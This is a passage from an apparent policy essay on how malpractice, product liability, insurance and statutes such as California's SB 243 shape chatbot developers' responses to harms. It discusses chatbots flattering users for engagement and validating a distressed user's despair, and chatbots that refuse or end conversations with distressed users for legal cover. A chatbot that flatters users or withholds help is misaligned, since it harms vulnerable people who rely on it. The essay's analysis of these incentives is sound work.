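Evidence from childbirth complicates this picture. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study two kinds of liability reform that people often lump together. One caps damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a careless doctor's insurer has to pay. The other limits the "deep pockets" rule, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from a defendant responsible for only a small part of the harm. This limit ties a doctor's liability more closely to the doctor's own conduct.

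The table gives the main estimates from the working-paper version, Currie and MacLeod (2006).

| Reform | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications | Low scores for the baby's condition at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | up about 5% | up 6% | no effect |
| Limit on the deep pockets rule | down about 7% | down 13% | no effect |

Doctors performed more caesareans when they had less to fear from lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod argue that some doctors were already doing too many, because a caesarean paid roughly twice as much as a normal delivery and took less time, and that the threat of a lawsuit held them back. Doctors also did fewer caesareans in the year before a court struck down a cap on damages, when they could expect to lose its protection for deliveries they had already performed. That timing makes it more likely that they were responding to the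 law. The estimate of how caps affected complications is shakier, because it becomes less certain when the researchers leave out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

If the families are right about engagement, flattery is a harmful but profitable practice for chatbot developers, as caesareans were for these doctors, and liability could reduce it. However, other researchers have not consistently found the same effect in childbirth. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, counted ten findings that reforms reduced intensive obstetric procedures, ten that they increased them and 30 with no clear effect.

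Their review covers more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform. Caps on damages for pain and suffering generally led to fewer services outside obstetrics and diagnosis, while patients mostly did no worse. For diagnostic tests, where defensive practice ought to be easiest to see, results were mixed, so the 22% from military hospitals should not be taken as typical. (The review has not been through peer review, and a hospital association, whose members benefit from lower liability, funded it.)

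### Whether lawsuits made patients safer

The studies of spending show that some care was wasteful. There is also only weak evidence that the threat of being sued prevents medical injuries. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link.

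*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objects that grouping subtle legal changes with large ones may have biased the result towards finding no effect. Doctors often know their state's law only vaguely, so a minor reform may not affect them.

Later evidence supports deterrence somewhat more. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. Patient safety generally fell after the caps, according to the abstract of their working paper, which is reproduced in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*. In the published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), Zabinski and Black associated caps with more preventable injuries in hospitals.

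*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after caps on damages, but it did find signs that treatment improved when a state began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. For chatbots, this suggests that what courts count as careful behaviour may matter at least as much as the amount they award. Courts could formally raise the standard by requiring either better conversations or faster referrals.

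Liability may also deter doctors less than it deters developers. Malpractice insurers set premiums by specialty and area, not by a doctor's own record, and claims rarely exceed what the insurance covers. Being careful therefore saves a doctor little on premiums, though a lawsuit still takes time and damages the doctor's reputation. A developer with hundreds of millions of people using a single model may face many claims over the same flaw, and can fix it for every user at once.

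### Extra scans and missing conversations

Doctors who practise defensively usually give patients more services, which an insurer or a government programme pays for, while a defensive chatbot gives users less help, at almost no cost to the developer unless they leave. The results for patients and users may also differ, because an unnecessary scan sometimes finds a real tumour, but a user gets no help from a conversation the chatbot has ended.

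A chatbot's crisis referral resembles a doctor's defensive referral but usually provides less help. One British family doctor in the interview studies admitted sending some patients to a breast clinic partly because a missed cancer would look bad in court. Those patients still got an appointment with a specialist. A distressed man who receives only a phone number has to make the call himself, and he may have turned to the chatbot because he could not face calling.

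The better comparison is therefore with the 42% of Pennsylvania doctors who restricted their practice, not the 92% who ordered extra tests and referrals. Avoidance is harder to study because medical records leave out the patients a doctor turned away, so researchers have mostly counted doctors instead. Newswise also reports that Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that three years after a state directly limited awards, it had 3.3% more doctors than it would otherwise have had.

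Other studies support a modest effect. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, one found that caps raised the number of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in others, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits had kept doctors away. Several others found no effect on the number of doctors. A state can also gain doctors even if none of them accept the difficult patients they used to avoid.

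Avoidance may also explain why some studies find little effect on spending. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* points out that when the risk of a lawsuit falls, doctors may order fewer pointless tests but also accept riskier patients, who need more tests. These changes have opposite effects on total spending, so a study could find no change even if doctors had done both.

Both kinds of defensive behaviour would shorten a chatbot's conversations with distressed users, whether the developer adds hotline messages for the sake of appearances or turns those users away. Avoidance should also cost developers less than it costs surgeons, who lose a large fee with each operation they turn down. If anything, liability would probably encourage avoidance more in general-purpose chatbots than it has in medicine.

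### Anaesthesia, where claims became evidence

The best case for deterrence in medicine comes from anaesthesia. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid high malpractice premiums, and their mistakes often killed patients or left them with brain damage. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and recorded what had gone wrong.

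Many patients had suffered because nobody noticed in time that they were short of oxygen. Sometimes the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989), John Tinker and colleagues reviewed 1,175 claims and judged that additional monitors could have prevented just under a third of the injuries. The most useful would have been a clip that measures oxygen in the blood and a device that detects carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

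Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, partly because their insurer was paying out so much on anaesthesia claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists followed with its own standards in 1986 and later added blood-oxygen monitors to them. Anaesthesiologists' malpractice premiums fell considerably over the next two decades, and anaesthesia became much safer.

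It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the monitors. A trial published in 1993 randomly assigned more than 20,000 surgical patients to have the oxygen monitor or not. Staff detected far more oxygen shortages with the monitor, but the researchers found no significant difference in deaths or serious complications. In 2006, Frederick Cheney and colleagues reexamined the claims files and found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had started falling before the standards were introduced, apparently regardless of the new monitors. Better drugs and training probably account for some of the improvement. Anaesthetists did learn about a common failure from the claims files, but we can't tell from those files how many lives the resulting standards saved.

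Chatbot developers could use lawsuits in a similar way. Pooled transcripts from many cases might show how conversations deteriorate, for example whether the trouble usually begins when the model first agrees that the user's family does not understand him. Researchers could then test models for that pattern. But anaesthetists had thousands of files from many insurers, and reviewers could learn from them without anyone publishing patients' names. The chatbot cases are few, and companies often settle them privately.

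An anaesthetist also can't leave an unconscious patient and has to respond to an alarm by treating them, which is partly why better detection led to better care in anaesthesia. A developer whose classifier raises an alarm can instead end the conversation.

### Manufacturers and their suppliers

Liability can give a manufacturer a reason to invent safer products, but high enough liability can also make it stop selling. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore looked for both effects in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) by comparing large American manufacturers with different liability costs.

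When liability costs were low to moderate, higher costs were associated with more research and more new products. When costs were very high, the relationship reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims for design defects.

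This is the most encouraging result for those who expect lawsuits to improve chatbots, because retraining a model is a form of product research. But companies in different industries differ in many ways besides liability, and a study of research spending can't show that the new products injured fewer people. A toaster maker also has to find a safer design or leave the market, whereas a chatbot developer can keep selling its product and have it refuse only the conversations its lawyers consider risky.

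Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case in which companies did leave the market. In the 1980s a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants containing a DuPont polymer. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a cheap raw material. DuPont won most of these suits but spent far more on legal costs than it could earn from implants. After these suits and a wave of others over silicone breast implants, DuPont and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

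In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers' risk increased. Implant patents fell sharply. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not change significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. The decline hurt implant makers and patients who needed a better pacemaker or artificial joint, including people the jaw implants had never harmed.

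In an earlier article, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, which suggests that more liability does not always mean less innovation. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may have had less reason to buy safer equipment.

The implant case resembles the supply of AI models to smaller companies. Google, one of Character Technologies' suppliers, became a defendant in Megan Garcia's suit. A large developer that earns little from companion apps or mental health start-ups could stop selling them access to its models because the legal risk outweighs the income. The apps could still use models that anyone can download, as Character.AI did, so they would have more options than the implant makers had. But they might end up with a model whose maker had done less to make it safe.

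### The social media trials

Social media companies earn money by holding the attention of people whom their products may harm, and the families say chatbot developers do the same. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who blamed years of compulsive use for her anxiety, depression and distorted view of her body. The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US for hooking kids* describes it as the first personal injury case of this kind to reach trial. The jury awarded $6m, with $4.2m to come from Meta and $1.8m from Google (Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026)).

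On 9 June the judge refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta had argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims. According to Mondaq, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She had told the jurors not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects. Both companies have appealed, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so a higher court may still reject her reasoning.

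The distinction between design and content is easier to draw for Instagram than for ChatGPT. A company can switch off autoplay or endless scrolling without changing any posts. A chatbot has some such features, including memory, but the families' main complaint is about how the model responds. The chatbot plaintiffs have a stronger position on Section 230 than the social media plaintiffs, though, because the developer's own model generated the words.

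#### Money and promises

The award itself was too small to affect Meta. Other cases cost it more:

- In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375m for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. A judge later added $567m after finding that the company was a public nuisance, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). Meta is appealing against the jury's verdict.
- In May, Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google agreed to pay a Kentucky school district a combined $27m shortly before trial.
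- In August, Meta settled with California and other states days into a trial in Oakland. Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026) reports that the agreement came with 130 pages of promised changes to the platforms.
- In October, Meta settled with two teenagers who were about to take it to trial in Los Angeles, which left Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)). The Korea Times values the August deal at up to $18bn.

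Seventeen billion dollars is about 4,000 times Meta's share of the Los Angeles award. But thousands of similar private suits were pending, and Meta could use the award to estimate what each might be worth. The verdict may have made Meta more willing to settle with the states, but the company had strong reasons to settle anyway, because the states were seeking as much as $1.4 trillion.

The August agreement contains the clearest documented redesign to follow from this litigation. State governments negotiated the changes using consumer protection powers that the bereaved families do not have, and no jury ordered them. The changes are still promises, and nobody has had time to measure whether teenagers are better off. The eight states now suing OpenAI could seek a similar agreement, and its terms would determine whether OpenAI had to improve its model or mainly add age checks and parental alerts.

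#### What the trials revealed about internal decisions

Testimony in the Oakland trial suggests why a company might not have made such changes earlier. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told jurors that the company had forbidden his team from making safety settings the default for teenagers because this might reduce the time they spent on the app. His account supports the deterrence argument, since it describes Meta rejecting a safer design when doing so carried no financial penalty.

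Other evidence supports the worry about defensive practice. In a July 2023 exchange, Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, complained that company lawyers had removed figures on teenagers' exposure to material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from a presentation to senior executives. The lawyers were apparently worried that the executives might later have to testify about the figures. "At this point I feel we are purposefully omitting stats," Fogu wrote, adding that the figures could change the outcome of the discussion.

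If his account is right, the prospect of discovery kept safety information from the people who could have acted on it. This is stronger evidence than the earlier reasoning about chatbot classifiers, because it concerns an actual decision at a technology company. It is still one employee's account of one presentation, and the case settled before the jury could assess it. Discovery also exposed the exchange, so a company that hides figures this way risks looking worse in court than the figures themselves would have made it look.

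### When paperwork passes for compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond to laws that do not say exactly what compliance requires. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to avoid it. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Courts and regulators can see these measures even if managers go on hiring and promoting as before, which Edelman called symbolic compliance.

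In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about 1,000 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated an employer's policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Personnel managers and lawyers had recommended these measures to one another as good practice, and the courts eventually adopted the employers' idea of what the law required.

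Something similar could happen with chatbots. Developers might all adopt crisis protocols, expert advisory panels and parental controls, and their lawyers could then present these to judges as the industry's standard of care. Companies with these measures would look careful, and a judge might never ask how their models respond in the third hour of a conversation.

Medicine offers some support for this worry. In the studies Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change. Some felt it took time away from care, especially emotional support. But government targets and professional guidelines also create paperwork, so lawsuits were only part of the cause.

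Symbolic measures sometimes have real effects. Edelman and Stephen Petterson reported in 1999 that equal opportunity offices did little directly for the employment of women and minorities, but made employers more likely to run recruitment programmes that did help. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training achieved little, but that there were more women and Black people in management after employers made particular staff or a committee responsible for progress. A developer's safety office might likewise matter if it had the authority to delay a release, but much less if it mainly wrote reports.

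Courts could also check a chatbot's behavior more easily than an employer's. An expert witness can run a thousand variations of a conversation through a model and count the bad replies, while nobody can rerun a promotion decision with slightly different candidates. This works only if the developer keeps the version of the model that the person used and gives the plaintiff's expert access to it.

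## How the details of liability rules change what developers do

An expert can present a count of a model's bad replies in court only if the legal claim makes those replies relevant. Some claims do, while others depend on whether the company checked ages or displayed a warning. The kind of liability developers face therefore matters as well as the amount, because two rules that cost a developer the same amount can make very different changes the cheapest way to reduce its liability.

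### The line between an app and its words

Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's product claims proceed only if they arose from defects in Character.AI's app, not from ideas or expressions in it. A developer's lawyer would probably start with the features Conway treated as design, such as age checks, a way to report problems and a setting that blocks indecent material. A company can build these external safeguards quickly and show them to a judge. Retraining the characters to respond better to a despairing teenager costs more, and it might not reduce the company's product liability if a court treats their replies as expression.

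There is a good reason for the distinction. FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warns that without First Amendment protection for AI output, people could sue to make developers remove views they dislike. A developer facing such suits might have its model refuse any controversial subject.

But Conway also counted the characters' human mannerisms as design. She accepted that Google could be liable for making a component, the underlying language model, that was allegedly defective because of its human-like manner. Moody's, which analyses risks for insurers, notes that this goes further than the social media cases, in which plaintiffs had sued only the platforms. This possible liability gives a supplier a reason to check how its model behaves in customers' apps, or to stop supplying those customers.

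Courts could also treat sycophancy as a design flaw without judging the ideas a model expresses. A sycophantic model would agree with the man in the earlier example whether he believed that his children need him or that they would be better off without him. An expert could test both versions and show the jury that the model agrees each time. A ruling on this basis would give developers a reason to retrain the model without restricting which opinions it can express.

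No direct evidence yet shows that Conway's distinction has changed what developers spend money on. Character.AI introduced its crisis pop-up, model for teenagers and hourly reminder before she ruled. Negligence claims, which do not require a defective product, also give a company some reason to care about what its characters say.

### Warnings and alternative designs

A disclaimer is the cheapest way for a developer to answer a failure-to-warn claim, and it can help if it reaches the right person in time. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. But a disclaimer does little for someone three hours into a conversation. In Florida, knowing of the danger defeats the claim, so a disclaimer can protect the company even when the user reads it and keeps using the app.

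A company cannot answer a design claim so easily with a paragraph of text. If the plaintiff's reasonable alternative design is a model that responds better to distress, the developer has to retrain its model to match. But the families' lawyers often name refusal as the alternative, partly because it is easier to prove.

The American Law Institute's 1998 guidance partly addresses this. It does not count an alternative design as reasonable if the design would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but introduced equal or greater dangers. In the invented example, refusing would fail this test because it prevents eight harms that somebody could sue over and causes 30 others. OpenAI could make the same argument against automatic endings, but it would need evidence about the people those endings harm. The rule would give developers a reason to measure the help their models withhold. It would not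 help them in a California case that rests on consumer expectations.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would shift the burden of proof to developers. According to Public Knowledge, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. That seems fair in one respect, since the developer has the test results and the logs. But a chatbot can always refuse, so a developer could rarely show that no safer design existed unless courts found refusal to be an unreasonable alternative. Public Knowledge also worries that open-source developers would stop releasing models because they cannot control what others build with them.

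### Repairs and tests as evidence

A developer may hesitate to improve its model if a jury will take the improvement as proof that the old one was defective. *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is not an admission of fault, because careful companies also learn from accidents. More importantly, it said, courts should not discourage companies from making their products safer. The Third Circuit called this a "strong public policy" in *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004).

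A 1997 amendment extended the rule to product defects. Most federal appeals courts had already applied it that way, according to Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses*, which is about the Tenth Circuit's refusal to do so.

The protection has limits. The rule allows evidence of later changes to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. If OpenAI told a federal jury that it could not have made its models less agreeable, the plaintiffs could respond with the results of its October 2025 retraining. OpenAI could avoid this by conceding that the change was feasible. Under *Diehl*, the rule also does not cover changes made by someone other than the defendant, so a family suing OpenAI could point to improvements at Anthropic.

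California's rule is less protective. Its evidence code also excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, but in the 1970s the state's supreme court declined to apply that exclusion to strict product liability in *Ault v. International Harvester*. The judges thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave its product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. Other states have disagreed, including Minnesota, where a 1987 decision rejected *Ault*, according to a committee comment published by the state's legislature.

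In *Raine*, a California jury could therefore consider OpenAI's retraining when deciding whether GPT-4o was defective, but not when deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent. This apparently didn't deter OpenAI, which retrained GPT-5 and published scores showing how badly the August version had done within two months of the Raines' suit. That mildly supports the reasoning in *Ault*, though other companies may have held back changes without outsiders knowing.

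Neither version of the rule excludes evidence of improvements made before the injury. Suppose GPT-4o had validated a user's despair in January 2026 and the user had then died. OpenAI had already retrained GPT-5 in October 2025 to avoid such responses, so the user's family could use the retraining as evidence, even in federal court. Developers therefore have a reason to retire an old model soon after fixing the new one.

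Evidence rules usually protect safety tests less than repairs. A test does not prevent an injury by itself, so plaintiffs may be able to use its results even when Rule 407 excludes evidence of the repair that followed. A developer that fears this might run fewer tests or keep the results from executives, as Francesco Fogu said Meta's lawyers had done.

Most American states shield hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from discovery to encourage doctors to be frank. Legislatures could protect chatbot tests the same way, but families would then lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew. A compromise would protect only results that the developer promptly gave to an independent body and acted on.

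### Settlements and companies that cannot pay

A family that settles gets money sooner and avoids demands such as OpenAI's request for the guest list at Adam Raine's memorial. But if the terms are secret, other developers don't learn how much the company paid or for which failures. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 also stops later plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Garcia's settlement therefore set no standard for how a chatbot should treat a teenager. The parties could keep the amount private and still publish what the company agreed to change, as Meta and the states did in their August agreement.

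Damages also have much less effect on a *judgment-proof* defendant, one with too little money or insurance to pay what a court awards. Suppose the invented developer has only $25m, and treat its expected payouts as certain.

| Choice | Full cost | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | $100m | $0 |
| Retrain it | $50m | $0 |
| Refuse | $21m | $4m |

Retraining would prevent seven harms, but the company would still go bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to retrain the model rather than keep it as it is. It can survive only by making the model refuse. A company with $10m would fail whatever it did, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to change anything. Larger awards would not help in either case.

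Plaintiffs can get around this by suing a richer defendant, as Garcia did when she named Google, but suppliers may then leave the market, as DuPont did. At the other extreme, Public Knowledge calls an occasional lawsuit "a mere nuisance" for OpenAI, though dozens of suits and action by several states are a greater threat.

### Insurance

Governments often require people to insure against harm they couldn't otherwise pay for, as they do with drivers. Small chatbot companies might struggle to buy such insurance. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times' reprint of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that Munich Re will cover at most $50m under its policy for AI errors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sold it.

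Insurers can also now exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions in January 2026. Two of them exclude bodily injury, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). One of these applies to cover for products, which might otherwise pay for a claim over a chatbot-linked death. The insurer Berkley goes further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

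It is harder to say how many policies contain such exclusions. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. But these are regulatory filings for policies that contractors buy. They let insurers use an exclusion but don't show that any customer's policy includes it. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

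With the insurance exclusions, a large developer would pay families from its own funds, which would strengthen deterrence. A small developer would be more likely to lack the money to pay a court judgment or to leave the market.

Where insurers do offer cover, they can demand safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that they often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make mistakes, in effect auditing it with their own money at stake. That could improve models. But insurers pay for successful claims, and unless courts also hold developers liable for withheld help, they pay nothing when a chatbot turns someone away. They then have the same reason to prefer refusal as the invented developer.

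The terms of an insurance policy might also discourage retraining. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so a developer might need its insurer's approval before replacing that model.

Insurance can also discourage candour. David Sacks, a member of the White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might sometimes deny executives personal cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He thought this would strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement. The risk of being denied cover could equally make executives prefer not to receive such reports.

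### California's SB 243

Legislatures can specify the response they want instead of leaving it to the developer. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they maintain "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

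Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't limit this right to users, so bereaved parents could try to rely on it. It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots. In *SB 300* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

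A classifier and a banner would satisfy the only part of the protocol that the law spells out. The law does not require the chatbot to stop talking afterwards, so a model that gives the crisis number and keeps helping would comply. But other provisions favour refusal. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. They must also describe any protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", and the simplest way to meet this requirement is to make the model refuse.

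An earlier version of the bill came closer to checking how models behave. It required regular independent audits and an annual count of how often a chatbot had raised suicide with a user, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers then replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later Legislature analysis. The final law requires a count of the notices companies display but does not measure what their chatbots say.

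SB 243 does have two strengths. It gives at least some help to people who need a crisis line, and obeying it does not protect a company from other claims. A family can still argue that a model was defective even if the company displayed every notice the law requires.

Small changes in wording could make the law much stricter. California's SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from producing sexual images for users known to be minors. SB 300, which the state Senate passed 38–0, would remove those words and require companies to prevent sexual exchanges with minors. Industry groups called this "de facto strict liability" that would treat careful companies like careless ones. The Assembly committee agreed that companies could then be liable whatever precautions they had taken.

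A child loses very little when a chatbot firmly refuses sexual content. But if lawmakers used the same wording for conversations about suicide, a single bad reply could make a developer liable, and the developer's safest option would be to end every such conversation or exclude minors altogether.

### Shields and safe harbours

A liability shield like the one Techdirt wants would let developers help users without fear of lawsuits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry, and a shield would prevent that too. But an unconditional shield protects a flattering model as much as a helpful one, so the invented developer would go back to keeping its old model.

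A *safe harbour* protects only those who meet a set standard. Suppose a developer owed no damages if its model passed an independent test that checked for both harmful replies and withheld help. Retraining would then cost the invented developer $20m, because the developer would owe nothing for the three remaining harms. Refusing would still cost $21m, because a model that turned everybody away would fail the test. Retraining would become the cheapest choice, but only by $1m.

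That result depends on what the test measures. If it counted only harmful replies, the refusing model would also pass, and refusing would cost just $1m in lost revenue. A badly designed safe harbour would therefore reward refusal even more than ordinary liability does.

A good test would resemble K-Bench but cover the finished product, including its memory. Testers would need to repeat it after each major update. No existing test reproduces months of daily conversation, so the protection should not extend to failures that appear only over that time. Otherwise developers would get immunity for the kind of harm the Raines allege.

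Safe harbours are also unfair to some families. In the example, families harmed by the retrained model would receive nothing. A legislature could rule out only punitive damages, but the developer would then still owe $30m and would go back to refusing. The legislature could instead pay those families from a public or industry-wide fund, which would preserve the incentive to retrain as long as a developer's contribution did not depend on how much harm its own model still caused.

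### Court orders and outside audits

The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The Raines and Kristie Carrier have asked for quarterly outside audits, which press accounts of the states' demands don't mention.

A court order can require a developer to retrain a model even if making it refuse more often would be cheaper, and it can protect every user at once. An auditor could then test the model in long conversations and report to the judge. For this to work, the order would have to set a measurable target, such as reducing how often the model endorses a user's hopeless beliefs without increasing how often it withholds help.

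Judges may prefer to order measures that are easier to supervise, such as age checks and hotline notices. An order about what a model says would also face a stronger First Amendment objection than an order about parental controls. And it could quickly become outdated, since OpenAI replaced its default model several times in the year after the Raines sued.

Because the states sued separately, OpenAI could face eight orders with different terms. A joint settlement could avoid this, but it might also leave out some of the broader demands. One of these, according to The Free Press Journal, would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. This demand has little to do with how ChatGPT answers distressed teenagers now.

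### Federal law that could displace state claims

Congress could override all these state rules, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The main federal efforts had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot abolish a family's negligence claim.

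The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would probably not affect the families' suits. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve protections for minors and generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the bill covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. As first written, though, the bill might have blocked a state from requiring audits of the largest developers.

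That may change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A bill that senators were drafting in September could matter more for these suits. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Its exact wording would determine whether it also blocked private lawsuits. In a 2008 case about medical devices, the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" also barred many injury claims, because a tort duty counts as a requirement. If Congress used similar words without preserving private suits, families could lose their claims, and federal officials would decide what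 the duty of care required.

Supporters of a national standard point out that conflicting state rules are costly. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But if Congress chose a poor national rule, such as one giving developers immunity in exchange for displaying a hotline notice, no state could correct it.

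### Which response each rule favours

The table shows the main responses each rule makes more attractive. "Evidence" means the text of a law requires the response or companies have responded this way to similar liability, and "reasoning" means the entry rests only on an argument about incentives. The table omits unconditional shields and secret settlements because they mainly make it easier to leave a model unchanged.

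| Rule | Refusal | Notice | External safeguard | Retraining | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claims for app defects but not expression | – | – | Reasoning | – | – |
| Failure to warn | – | Reasoning | – | – | – |
| Design defect, with refusal accepted as the safer design | Reasoning | – | – | – | – |
| Design defect, with harm from refusal counted | – | – | – | Reasoning | – |
| Liability for suppliers of models | – | – | Reasoning | Reasoning | Evidence (implant materials) |
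| Exclusion of later repairs from evidence | – | – | Reasoning | Reasoning | – |
| Damages against a company with little money | Reasoning | – | – | – | Reasoning |
| Insurance that depends on testing for likely claims | Reasoning | – | Reasoning | – | – |
| SB 243 | Reasoning | Evidence (text of the law) | Reasoning | – | – |
| Strict duty to prevent any harmful reply | Reasoning | – | Reasoning | – | Reasoning |
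| Safe harbour that tests only for harmful replies | Reasoning | – | – | – | – |
| Safe harbour that also tests for withheld help | – | – | – | Reasoning | – |
| Court order for specific features | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | – | – |
| Court order with audited targets for behaviour | – | – | – | Reasoning | – |
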